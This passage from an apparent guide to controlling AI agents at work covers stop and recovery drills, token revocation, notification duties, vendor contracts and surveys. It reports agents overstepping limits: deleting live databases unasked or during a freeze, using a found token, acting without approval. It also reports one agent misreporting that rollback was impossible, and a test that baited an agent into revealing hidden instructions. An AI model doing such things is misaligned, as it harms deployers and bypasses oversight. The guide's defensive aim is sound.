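| | Records to check | Checking time | Payments at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 5 hours | €126,000 |
| Ten changes an hour | 20 | 1 hour | €25,200 |
| Ten changes an hour, and someone pauses the agent at the first alert | 10 | 30 minutes | €12,600 |

The agent would reach the cap at about 09:12. Ten changes in 12 minutes is twice its usual daily number, so the cap should raise an alert as well as block further changes. Tarnbrook's actual rules are stricter. The agent stops after ten proposed changes in a day, and none takes effect until a clerk accepts it.

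Without those rules, Tarnbrook's response could run like this.

| Time | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Pause the agent | The clerk who noticed |
| 11:05 | Disable its accounts and revoke its tokens | Finance systems manager |
| 11:15 | Hold payments to the affected suppliers and pause dependent agents | Financial controller |
| 11:30 | Copy the logs and the wrong records | Internal auditor |
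| 12:00 to 14:30 | Restore the 100 records | Two clerks |
| From 12:00 | Decide whom to notify | Head of accounts payable and data protection officer |
| Next day at the earliest | Decide on a restart | Head of accounts payable |

### Who may stop the agent

Anyone who handles the agent's work should be able to pause it without asking permission, because an unnecessary one-hour pause delays 50 invoices, whereas pausing a faulty agent an hour late adds 50 wrong records. Revoking keys can break other processes and takes longer to reverse, so Tarnbrook leaves that to the finance systems manager and his deputy. Only the business owner may restart the agent. If an agent runs at night, somebody who can stop it has to be reachable then. If it runs on a vendor's servers, that person also needs the vendor's emergency contact, stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the affected systems.

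The stop control has to work from outside the agent, because the model processes an instruction to stop as text and may not follow it. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software companies. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code during a declared freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

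The missing control was separation of test data from live data. Replit used one database for both, so the agent could reach the live records while working on the app. Replit's chief executive responded with automatic separation of the two, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would let users enforce a freeze.

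### What a pause leaves running

Each way of stopping an agent leaves something active. Closing the chat window stops people from typing new requests, but other events can still start the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls the conditions under which an agent acts "triggers". At Tarnbrook, these might be a new email, a set time of day or a request from another agent.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
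|---|---|---|
| Closing or disabling the chat | New requests from people | Scheduled tasks, email triggers, runs already under way |
| Pausing the agent in its own platform | New runs, and in some products current ones | Valid tokens, sub-agents on other platforms |
| Deleting a connection in the agent's platform | That platform's use of the token | The token itself, if someone has a copy |
| Revoking the token at the connected system | Calls that use the token | Calls with other keys |
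| Disabling the agent's account in the connected system | Everything under that identity | Payments already drafted, agents with other identities |

Short-lived tokens help, but they don't stop an agent immediately. The invoice agent's tokens expire after an hour. If, at 11:00, the finance systems manager only blocked their renewal, a token issued just before then could work until almost noon, letting the agent process another 50 invoices. He should also disable the account, then make a harmless call with the old token to confirm that the accounting system refuses it.

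Someone who steals an agent's token can use it without the agent. Drift is a chat agent for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. According to law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that linked Drift to customers' Salesforce and Google Workspace accounts. The intruders used the tokens to take data from Salesforce customers, mostly between 8 and 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A customer that had only removed the Drift chat from its website would still have been exposed.

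The stolen tokens would have been of little use in August if they had expired quickly and couldn't be renewed from an unfamiliar network. The first response was also too narrow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. Eight days later, Google's researchers found that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

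#### The Composio breach of May 2026

Composio sells software that connects AI agents to other applications, so it stores keys for many companies. Composio (2026) says that an attacker broke into an internal agentic tool that monitored its infrastructure and reported faults. The attacker then reached the automated systems that repair connectors and finally ran code where customers' tools run. The leak included 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen others. The missing control was a barrier between the tool that reported faults and the systems that could change things.

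According to Composio's bulletin, deleting a connection in its product doesn't guarantee that the token stops working at the other service. Composio could not revoke some tokens, which it says belonged to under 5% of connections. Google, for example, won't revoke a token once somebody has deleted the application it belongs to, even though the token still works. An administrator should therefore revoke the tokens before deleting anything.

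Companies that relied on Composio had to act on incomplete information. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* says that Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then late the same day advised all users to change their keys. Hyperagent was more cautious, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026). On 23 May, after finding suspicious activity itself, it disabled every Composio connection without waiting for proof of misuse and checked for itself that the tokens no longer worked. It could not revoke the keys that users had typed in by hand, so it told users to do so at each service. Tarnbrook's register should record which keys the company can revoke itself and which it must contact someone else to revoke.

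### Queued payments and dependent agents

Disabling the agent's account doesn't cancel the payments it has already drafted. At 15:30 the accounting system would send them to the bank accounts listed in the supplier records at that time. The financial controller should hold all payments to the affected suppliers, including those drafted before 09:00, because they would also go to the wrong bank accounts.

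Pausing the agent will leave some invoices half finished. If the pause falls between the agent's fifth and sixth calls, the supplier's record shows the invoice but no payment draft exists. After a restart, the agent might skip that invoice because it looks processed, or process it again and pay twice. Staff can find these invoices by using the mail server and the accounting system to list invoices without drafts.

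Other agents may have used the wrong data. If Tarnbrook's statement agent ran that morning, a supplier might have received another supplier's account number. The controller can use the register to find which agents read bank details and pause them. Agents that read only unaffected fields can continue.

### Copying the evidence, then undoing the damage

To reconstruct the agent's steps later, the internal auditor needs copies of the incorrect records, the agent's instructions and settings, and its logs before clerks correct anything or the vendor installs a fix. A fix can replace the version that caused the fault, and deleting the agent may delete its history. The auditor should also export any vendor log with a short retention period. Hyperagent advised customers to download audit logs for the whole period of possible exposure.

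Tarnbrook should restore only what the agent changed. Restoring the whole database to its 08:59 state would also erase two hours of everyone else's work. The accounting system keeps each supplier's earlier account numbers, so the clerks can restore them one by one. If an invoice shows a new account, a clerk calls the supplier. The clerks also need to find the first wrong record, since 11:00 is only when somebody noticed the problem.

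Deployers should not rely on an agent's account of whether its actions can be undone. Replit's agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data himself.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab, of the hosting company Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine with access to the whole account. Nobody had asked it to delete a database. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups also seemed to have disappeared, though Railway later recovered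 everything.

Two controls were missing: a token limited to the task and an undo period that applied however the command was sent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour undo period for its programming interface too. Deployers should test undo through the route their agents use, since deletions that staff can reverse may be permanent when an agent makes them.

Some of an agent's actions affect outsiders, and the deployer can't reverse those effects alone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on 11 August about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without its user's approval. It reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user had no control requiring approval before the agent did anything that affected someone else. The gym's system also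 seems to have failed to enforce its own booking rules. The notice recommends human review, particularly where agents deal with outside services or other people.

### Whom to tell, and by when

The deadlines run during the repair, so someone other than the people fixing the fault should handle notification. The main duties in the EU are:

| Whom to tell | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
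| The provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | A serious incident with a high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | Immediately |
| The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | The deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed, from the same date | Without undue delay, and it must suspend use |
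| The data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| The people whose data it was | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| The national cyber security authority or response team | A significant incident at an organisation covered by the NIS2 directive, the EU's cyber security law for important sectors | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, a fuller report within 72 hours, a final one about a month later |
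| The financial supervisor | A major technology incident at a financial firm covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The recruitment agent could cause such a breach by rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require Tarnbrook to report the wrong bank details. Tarnbrook should still tell the software firm at once, because other customers may have the same faulty update.

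The GDPR may apply, because some suppliers are sole traders. Accidentally altering or disclosing their personal data can be a breach. If the clerks restore every number before any payment leaves, the risk to people is probably low enough that Tarnbrook only has to record the breach internally. If the statement agent has emailed a sole trader's account number to another business, the data protection officer has to judge the risk. If he establishes the disclosure at 14:00 on a Tuesday and decides that the authority must be notified, the 72-hour deadline is 14:00 on Friday. Weekends count. The first notice can be incomplete, so missing details are no reason to wait.

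NIS2 covers some wholesalers, including large food wholesalers, so Tarnbrook needs to know beforehand whether it is one of them. Other notifications have no statutory deadline but are more urgent. If any payment has gone out, Tarnbrook should call the bank first, because the chance of recovering the money falls quickly. Insurance policies and customer contracts may also set time limits. Tarnbrook should keep a list of whom to notify, with phone numbers, in the agent's register entry.

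### Working without the agent

Stopping an agent can do harm if a business process depends on it. Composio deleted all its older customer keys on the evening of 23 May, and customers that had not created new ones lost service. It had to weigh that disruption against leaving stolen keys in use. At Tarnbrook, a long pause means late payments, and some suppliers may hold back deliveries.

A partial stop sometimes avoids this. The six agencies recommend "graceful degradation", which means keeping some functions running when others fail. Tarnbrook could take away the agent's right to change bank details and let it keep reading invoices and preparing drafts. That suits a fault with a known and narrow cause. If an attacker may control the agent, Tarnbrook should stop the agent completely, because nobody knows which other functions are affected.

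While the agent is fully stopped, the clerks have to process invoices by hand. At six minutes each, a day's 400 invoices take 40 hours, or about six clerks working seven hours. Tarnbrook probably can't spare six, so it should sort the invoices by due date. If 60 a day are urgent, one clerk can handle them in six hours, and the other 340 wait. After two days the backlog is 680. The agent normally prepares 400 drafts a day and its cap is 500, which leaves spare capacity for 100 more, so the backlog takes about seven working days to clear. Raising the cap would be quicker, but it would loosen a limit just after the agent had failed.

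The calculation assumes the clerks can still do the work. Clerks who have only approved an agent's proposals for a year may be out of practice and need 12 minutes per invoice instead of six. Tarnbrook would then need twelve clerks to keep up. The weekly practice of ten invoices by hand, which keeps the fallback usable, would take each clerk only an hour.

Tarnbrook could switch the agent off for half a day twice a year and time the manual process. This practice also uncovers obstacles other than a lack of skill. The clerks may have lost their right to create payment drafts when the agent took over, or the only person who knew how to handle foreign invoices may have left. Under pressure, a clerk may also offer to both enter invoices and release the payments, which would remove the separation of duties.

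### Deciding on a restart

The pressure to restart grows with the backlog, so Tarnbrook should write down the conditions in advance:

- The cause is known, or the agent has lost the right that made the harm possible.
- The technical owner has run the affected invoices through the corrected version in a test copy.
- The agent has new credentials, and its permissions match the register.
- The clerks have dealt with the half-finished invoices and the held payments.
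- The business owner has recorded her decision and the reasons for it.

The amount of testing needed depends on how often the fault occurs. A fault that affected every invoice would show up in the first few test cases. If it affected one in 100, a test of 20 invoices would miss it about four times out of five. By the rule of three, Tarnbrook would need to test about 300 invoices without an error to be 95% confident that the fault affected fewer than one in 100. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one that worked. A company that bought its agent can do this only if the vendor still offers the old version. On the first day back, the agent could process 50 invoices, with a clerk checking each one before finance releases any payment.

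People often disagree about what caused an incident, especially about whether to blame the AI. In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs was interrupted. Reuters cited a Financial Times report that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. According to The Decoder, Amazon explained that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

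On either account, the missing control was a limit on what that role could do. Amazon also added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The six agencies suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory for this kind of inquiry, because it looks for causes in the whole system. At Tarnbrook, that would mean asking both what was wrong with the update and why the accounting system accepted 100 changes of bank details in two hours.

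In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, one of which kept millions of customers from checking out for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents linked a trend of incidents to changes made with generative AI. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that an engineer's actions, not AI-written code, had caused it. Amazon's account suggests that it lacked a stronger check on changes before they reached the live site. If Tarnbrook's inquiry ends in a similar dispute, Tarnbrook can still restart the agent without the right to change bank details and leave those changes to the clerks.

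## Which controls a small, a mid-sized and a large organisation can put in place

Tarnbrook's controls depend on a finance systems manager, a financial controller and an internal auditor. A firm of 30 people may have none of them, while a large bank has a department for each. Organisations also differ in which controls their software supports. Some controls are settings in products they already pay for, but others need staff time, programmers or a vendor willing to help.

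### What each control needs

| Control | Product settings | Staff time | Own engineers | Vendor's help | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding rights the agent doesn't need | Often enough | Little | Sometimes, to restrict single fields | Sometimes | Strong: code enforces the limit, and excess access made several known incidents worse |
| Register with named owners | Helpful | A lot at first | None | To learn which features are agents | Indirect: surveys find many unknown agents, which doesn't prove that a register prevents harm |
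| Separate identity for each agent | Often enough | Little | For older systems | Often | Moderate: it makes actions traceable but prevents little by itself |
| Approval of selected actions | Sometimes | A lot, growing with volume | To build clear requests | To make the agent wait | Mixed: in experiments, people approved from a quarter to over 80% of harmful requests |
| Exported logs | Sometimes | Some | To link systems | Nearly always | Good for investigations, weak for prevention |
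| Automatic monitoring | Simple rules | To check alerts | To tune it | For a second model | Good for coding agents, mostly from vendors' own tests, and thin for office work |
| Random sample reviews | None | Moderate | None | None | Strong for common errors, very weak for rare fraud |
| Stop and recovery drills | Pause button | A few days a year | To revoke keys quickly | For agents on its servers | Based on incidents, not experiments |
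| Central gateway | None | Some | A lot | To route its agents through it | Thin: mostly companies' own accounts |

Organisations of every size should start by withholding rights from agents, because this takes little time and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, putting it last. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks companies hold back because they don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. He says they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

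Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review. An organisation that can't provide reviewers should not give its agents work that needs human review.

### A firm of 30 people

Suppose a design firm uses six agents that came with its email, accounting and sales software. It has an office manager and an outside IT contractor, but no security team. In the first month it could take one step a week:

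1. The office manager asks everyone which of their tasks now run without them, checks the software bills, and lists the six agents with an owner for each.
2. The contractor stops staff from connecting new applications to company accounts. He also removes the agents' rights to make payments, delete files and change bank details.
3. The firm's owner makes it a rule that a person releases each payment in the bank's own app, and that nobody accepts new bank details without calling a number already on file.
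4. The staff pause one agent, revoke its key and restore a deleted file, to find out whether they can.

After that, the firm needs about four hours a month. Two hours go to checking each agent's access and settings, at 20 minutes per agent, and two to reading 30 pieces of finished work, at four minutes each. An hour of training per person adds 30 hours a year. Finding no errors in 30 pieces of work only rules out an error rate above about 10%, so the firm should use agents where errors at that rate would be a nuisance rather than a danger.

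The firm shouldn't yet let an agent pay anyone, assess job applicants, send outsiders messages that nobody has read, or use a browser that is logged in to the bank. Some vendors offer full logs only on their enterprise plans, so the firm might not be able to trace a failure. It can still get much of the benefit by having a person check the agent's work. For example, entering ten invoices a day by hand takes an hour at six minutes each. If an agent fills in the forms and a person checks each one in two minutes, the work takes 20 minutes.

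Small firms may be tempted by free assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps such as Telegram. Its developers launched it with limited security controls. IMDA advises against installing it on a main work computer that holds sensitive data, or leaving it unsupervised for long periods. Following that advice requires a separate machine and someone to watch the agent, so a firm of 30 would usually do better without it.

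### Tarnbrook, with 2,000 people

Tarnbrook can't fix 40 agents in a month, so it starts with the eight in its high tier. Nandakumara argues that companies with agents already running don't need to complete an inventory first, because an agent is a familiar problem, a new identity with broad access and no defined role. That seems right as long as the search for unknown agents continues at the same time, since one of them may be more dangerous than any of the eight.

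In the first week, Tarnbrook names an owner for each of the eight agents and suspends any that nobody claims. In the second week, the technical owners remove unneeded rights and set caps. In the third week, Tarnbrook adds approval checkpoints and log exports. In the fourth week, it tests its stop procedure, plants its first bad requests and draws its first random sample. Each of the other 32 agents gets a review date within six months.

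Tarnbrook's steady effort would then be roughly as follows.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Eight agents, 35 requests a day each, three minutes per request | 280 |
| Sample reviews | 4,200 cases, four minutes each | 280 |
| Alerts | 100 a month for each of the eight agents, five minutes each | 67 |
| Regular reviews of agents | 76 a year, three hours each | 19 |
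| Total | | 646 |

At 140 working hours a month, that is the work of about 4.6 people, spread over many more because the reviewers aren't interchangeable.

Tarnbrook shouldn't yet let agents release payments, create supplier records, change their own permissions or reject applicants without a recruiter. It should also keep computer-use agents, which click and type like a person, out of the accounting system.

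These limits can loosen with experience. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews by Amazon Web Services (AWS) with 154 executives at 128 organisations. They recommend starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom gradually, like a new employee on probation. Tarnbrook could raise the €5,000 approval limit after three monthly samples of 300 invoices without an error, which would put the error rate below about 0.33%. But a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, so probation should start again with each new model.

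### A large regulated bank

A bank already has identity management, risk specialists and internal auditors, but it struggles to get them to apply one set of rules to a very large number of agents. Nandakumara says Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

In the first month, the bank should name that person for every agent that can change something, and grant no new write access until it has done so. It should compare live credentials with its register and revoke keys left over from abandoned pilots. It also needs to choose a central gateway, although building one will take much longer than a month.

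The bank can meanwhile test whether agents respect the boundaries between users. According to IMDA, when Knovel Engineering tested City Developments Limited's agent, it also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the agent would correct them and so reveal the rest.

Good first uses give agents access to sensitive information but no authority to act on it. In one of IMDA's case studies, agents at the private bank of OCBC, a Singapore banking group, read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. Each agent has a narrow task, and only a predefined workflow can start an agent. Staff check the work after the agents have assessed the documents and again at the end. The agents make no decisions about credit, risk or accepting a client.

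A bank with 1,000 agents and the same mix of risks as Tarnbrook's 40 would need 25 times as many hours for oversight, or 16,150 a month, which is the work of about 115 people. Sampling accounts for 7,000 of those hours. If the bank sorted its agents into 100 groups of ten similar ones and sampled each group as if it were a single agent, sampling would fall to 700 hours and the total to about 70 people, 50 of whom would still be needed for approvals.

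The bank shouldn't yet let agents decide on loans, accept clients, release payments or change live systems without review. Roughly three in ten of the 1,100 decision-makers surveyed would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work. It also seems wise to keep each vendor's agents inside that vendor's own product, as MSD does by default.

### What a deployer cannot do alone

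Even a bank with thousands of engineers usually can't inspect the model inside a purchased agent, so it can only test how the agent behaves. The Australian Signals Directorate's six-agency guidance warns that the results of current security tests may vary with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation.

Deployers can't prevent a vendor from updating its model without telling them, but they can test for the effects. Suppose Tarnbrook runs the same 200 past invoices through a test copy of the agent every Monday. If an update makes the agent mishandle 2% of invoices, the test has about a 98% chance of including at least one that it mishandles. If the update came just after a test, the agent could still process 2,000 invoices before the next one, about 40 of them wrongly. The test also wouldn't show whether the new model is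 easier to fool with a hostile email unless Tarnbrook added hostile emails.

A deployer can't recover records that a vendor never made. The deployer's own connected systems can record every change the agent makes in them, but not what else the agent read or passed on. IMDA notes that customers may not know what information an outside agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how the vendor stores and uses the data. If the vendor won't provide adequate logs and access controls, IMDA suggests finding another product, building one, or keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

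#### Contract terms that help

Tarnbrook could ask its software firm for these terms.

| Term | What to ask for | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of new models, tools and default settings, and same-day notice of urgent fixes | Show whether a change is safe, which Tarnbrook has to test |
| Log export | Automatic export of every tool call, with its inputs, result and user | Recover what the vendor doesn't record |
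| Incident notice | A call within 24 hours of a suspected breach, including one at the vendor's own suppliers | Undo misuse that happened before the call |
| Audit rights | A test copy, current assurance reports, and answers from the vendor's engineers after an incident | Explain why the model acted as it did |
| Division of responsibility | A list of what the agent may do, with the vendor liable if a product fault takes it further | Remove Tarnbrook's own legal duties |

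The list in the last row resembles what Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) calls an authorised action profile. The law firm suggests that the profile cover the agent's purpose, the systems it can reach, the actions it may take alone, those that need approval, and those it must never take. The firm's other suggestions include read-only access by default, caps on transactions, and a way to adjust each side's duties when the law changes.

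Mayer Brown also advises companies to confirm that an unauthorised transaction or disclosure would count as a breach of the contract. Even then, Tarnbrook could be left with a loss of €16,000 if a product fault sends €40,000 to a thief and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of €24,000.

A firm of 30 people can rarely negotiate a vendor's terms, but it can compare published terms and choose a vendor that already offers logs and notice of changes. A bank can refuse to sign, which may also improve the terms for smaller customers if the vendor changes its product to win the contract.

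### What the Singapore cases report

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework describes how companies and public agencies control their agents. Besides OCBC's, these cases contain useful details.

| Case | Use | Main controls | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos | IT support tickets | The agent acts alone only on requests that do little harm and that staff can undo | It replaced the old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences |
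| Cyber Sierra | Security questionnaires at a financial institution in Hong Kong | A second model and similarity scores check each answer, and the agent stops after three failed attempts | More than 100 hours of work fell to 15 minutes |
| Terminal 3 | Monthly payroll | A director authorises each pay cycle separately, and secure hardware blocks anything outside it | No figures |
| Ant International | Data checks and cyber security | Staff confirm a plain-language procedure before software turns it into code | No figures |
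| Workday | Recruitment and personnel | Fact sheets list what each agent can't do, and recommendations come with reasons | No figures |
| GovTech | Coding agents for government developers | A phased start, with outside connectors blocked at first | Practical lessons, no figures |
| Google and Singapore government agencies | Computer-use agents for public services | Realistic tests with people watching | Several faults found before wider use |

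The two cases with figures report time and money saved. None gives an error rate or compares the agent with the process it replaced, and all the accounts come from the organisations themselves. The cases are therefore good evidence that companies can build these controls, but weak evidence that the controls prevent harm.

Terminal 3's payroll agent is the most similar to Tarnbrook's invoice agent. Before each monthly run, the personnel director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a cap on the total bank transfer. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a protected area of the hardware. The agent sees only reference codes and the reasons for any flagged items, so a hostile instruction can't make it reveal an account number. The cap wouldn't stop a payment to a criminal who had already changed an employee's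 bank details by another route. Terminal 3 sells data privacy technology, so most companies would have to buy such a system.

GovTech's first approved route to outside connectors required developers to set up complicated software on their own machines. Developers found this inconvenient, so GovTech simplified the route. It also let agents run some commands in a restricted environment without asking for approval, to reduce the load on approvers.

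The Google project provides the most direct evidence of failure. An agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it acted as if it should use everything it had received. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to visit web addresses the attacker chose. Restricting the agent to approved websites could prevent those visits. Keeping unneeded personal details out of an application requires a judgement about what is relevant, which is much harder to write as a rule.

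### How many organisations have these controls

Recent surveys suggest that only about a third of organisations enforce the strictest controls on agents.

| Control | Share reporting it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for agents | 33% | EMA for Cequence Security, 202 technology and security leaders |
| Checking authorisation at the moment the agent acts | 34% | Same survey |
| A unique identity for each agent | 55% | Same survey |
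| Automatic containment within minutes | 32% | Same survey |
| Ability to see and audit every action | 49% | Help Net Security's survey of 1,100 |
| Defined controls in place while encouraging use of agents | 47% | OneTrust |
| Mature governance model for agents | 21% | Deloitte |
| Documented approach to responsible AI | 24% | European survey for AWS |

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the survey by EMA, an analyst firm. Help Net Security published OneTrust's results, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita published Deloitte's. As with the surveys on registers, most of the sponsors benefit if the gap looks large. With 202 respondents, EMA's 33% could be about 6.5 percentage points too high or too low, even if the sample was random.

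Respondents may overstate their controls. According to Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% trusted that their agents didn't have too much access, but only a third enforced such limits. In the survey of 1,100, 84% claimed to see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action. Specific questions, or better still tests, give a more realistic picture than asking leaders whether they feel in control.

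EMA also found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. This caused measurable harm in 29% of organisations, and the other 36% caught it in time. In the largest survey, of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half had AI that can act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). None of these figures shows whether organisations with stronger controls had fewer incidents.

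### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The six agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA is less strict and accepts more sensitive uses if the organisation limits what the agent can do, supervises it and judges the remaining risk tolerable. Many organisations have moved faster than either recommends. Of the 1,100 decision-makers, 70% now let AI take actions that needed human approval a year ago, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

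The agencies' best argument is that nobody can yet measure how safe a bounded agent is. Tests are unreliable, standards are immature, and a fault in one component can spread to others. A company that can't estimate the remaining risk can't sensibly decide to accept it. The agencies also point out that a company may be able to simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

The best argument for IMDA's approach is that harm depends on what an agent can do, and companies can restrict that. OCBC's agents read highly sensitive documents but can't move money or accept a client. A ban on sensitive work would exclude them but still allow an agent with carelessly granted permissions to do a routine task. Strict rules may also lead employees to use AI without the company's knowledge. According to Markovic, executives whom AWS interviewed said that slow reviews push employees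 towards unapproved tools.

In practice the two positions overlap. IMDA warns against using OpenClaw in its default form in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The six agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and widening access in stages, but they also describe approvals for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. IMDA and the agencies disagree mainly about how far to trust the limits on agents today. The agencies' advice seems right for a firm of 30, which lacks the people that IMDA's approach requires. The choice is less clear for Tarnbrook, and it depends more on the limits its accounting system enforces than on its clerks' vigilance.

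Better evidence would compare agents with the people they replace. If clerks send one payment in 50,000 to the wrong account, Tarnbrook would need about 150,000 agent payments without such an error to be 95% confident that its agent does no worse. That would take 19 months. Twenty similar companies could reach that number in one month by pooling their records, although a flaw in a shared product would affect them all at once. They would need to report failures honestly and record which controls each company had.

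It would also help to have determined, independent testers attack agents that have these limits in place. If they repeatedly got past limits like Tarnbrook's, the agencies' caution would be justified for payments. If they failed, and companies that banned sensitive uses had more unapproved agents than companies that allowed and supervised those uses, the evidence would favour IMDA's position.
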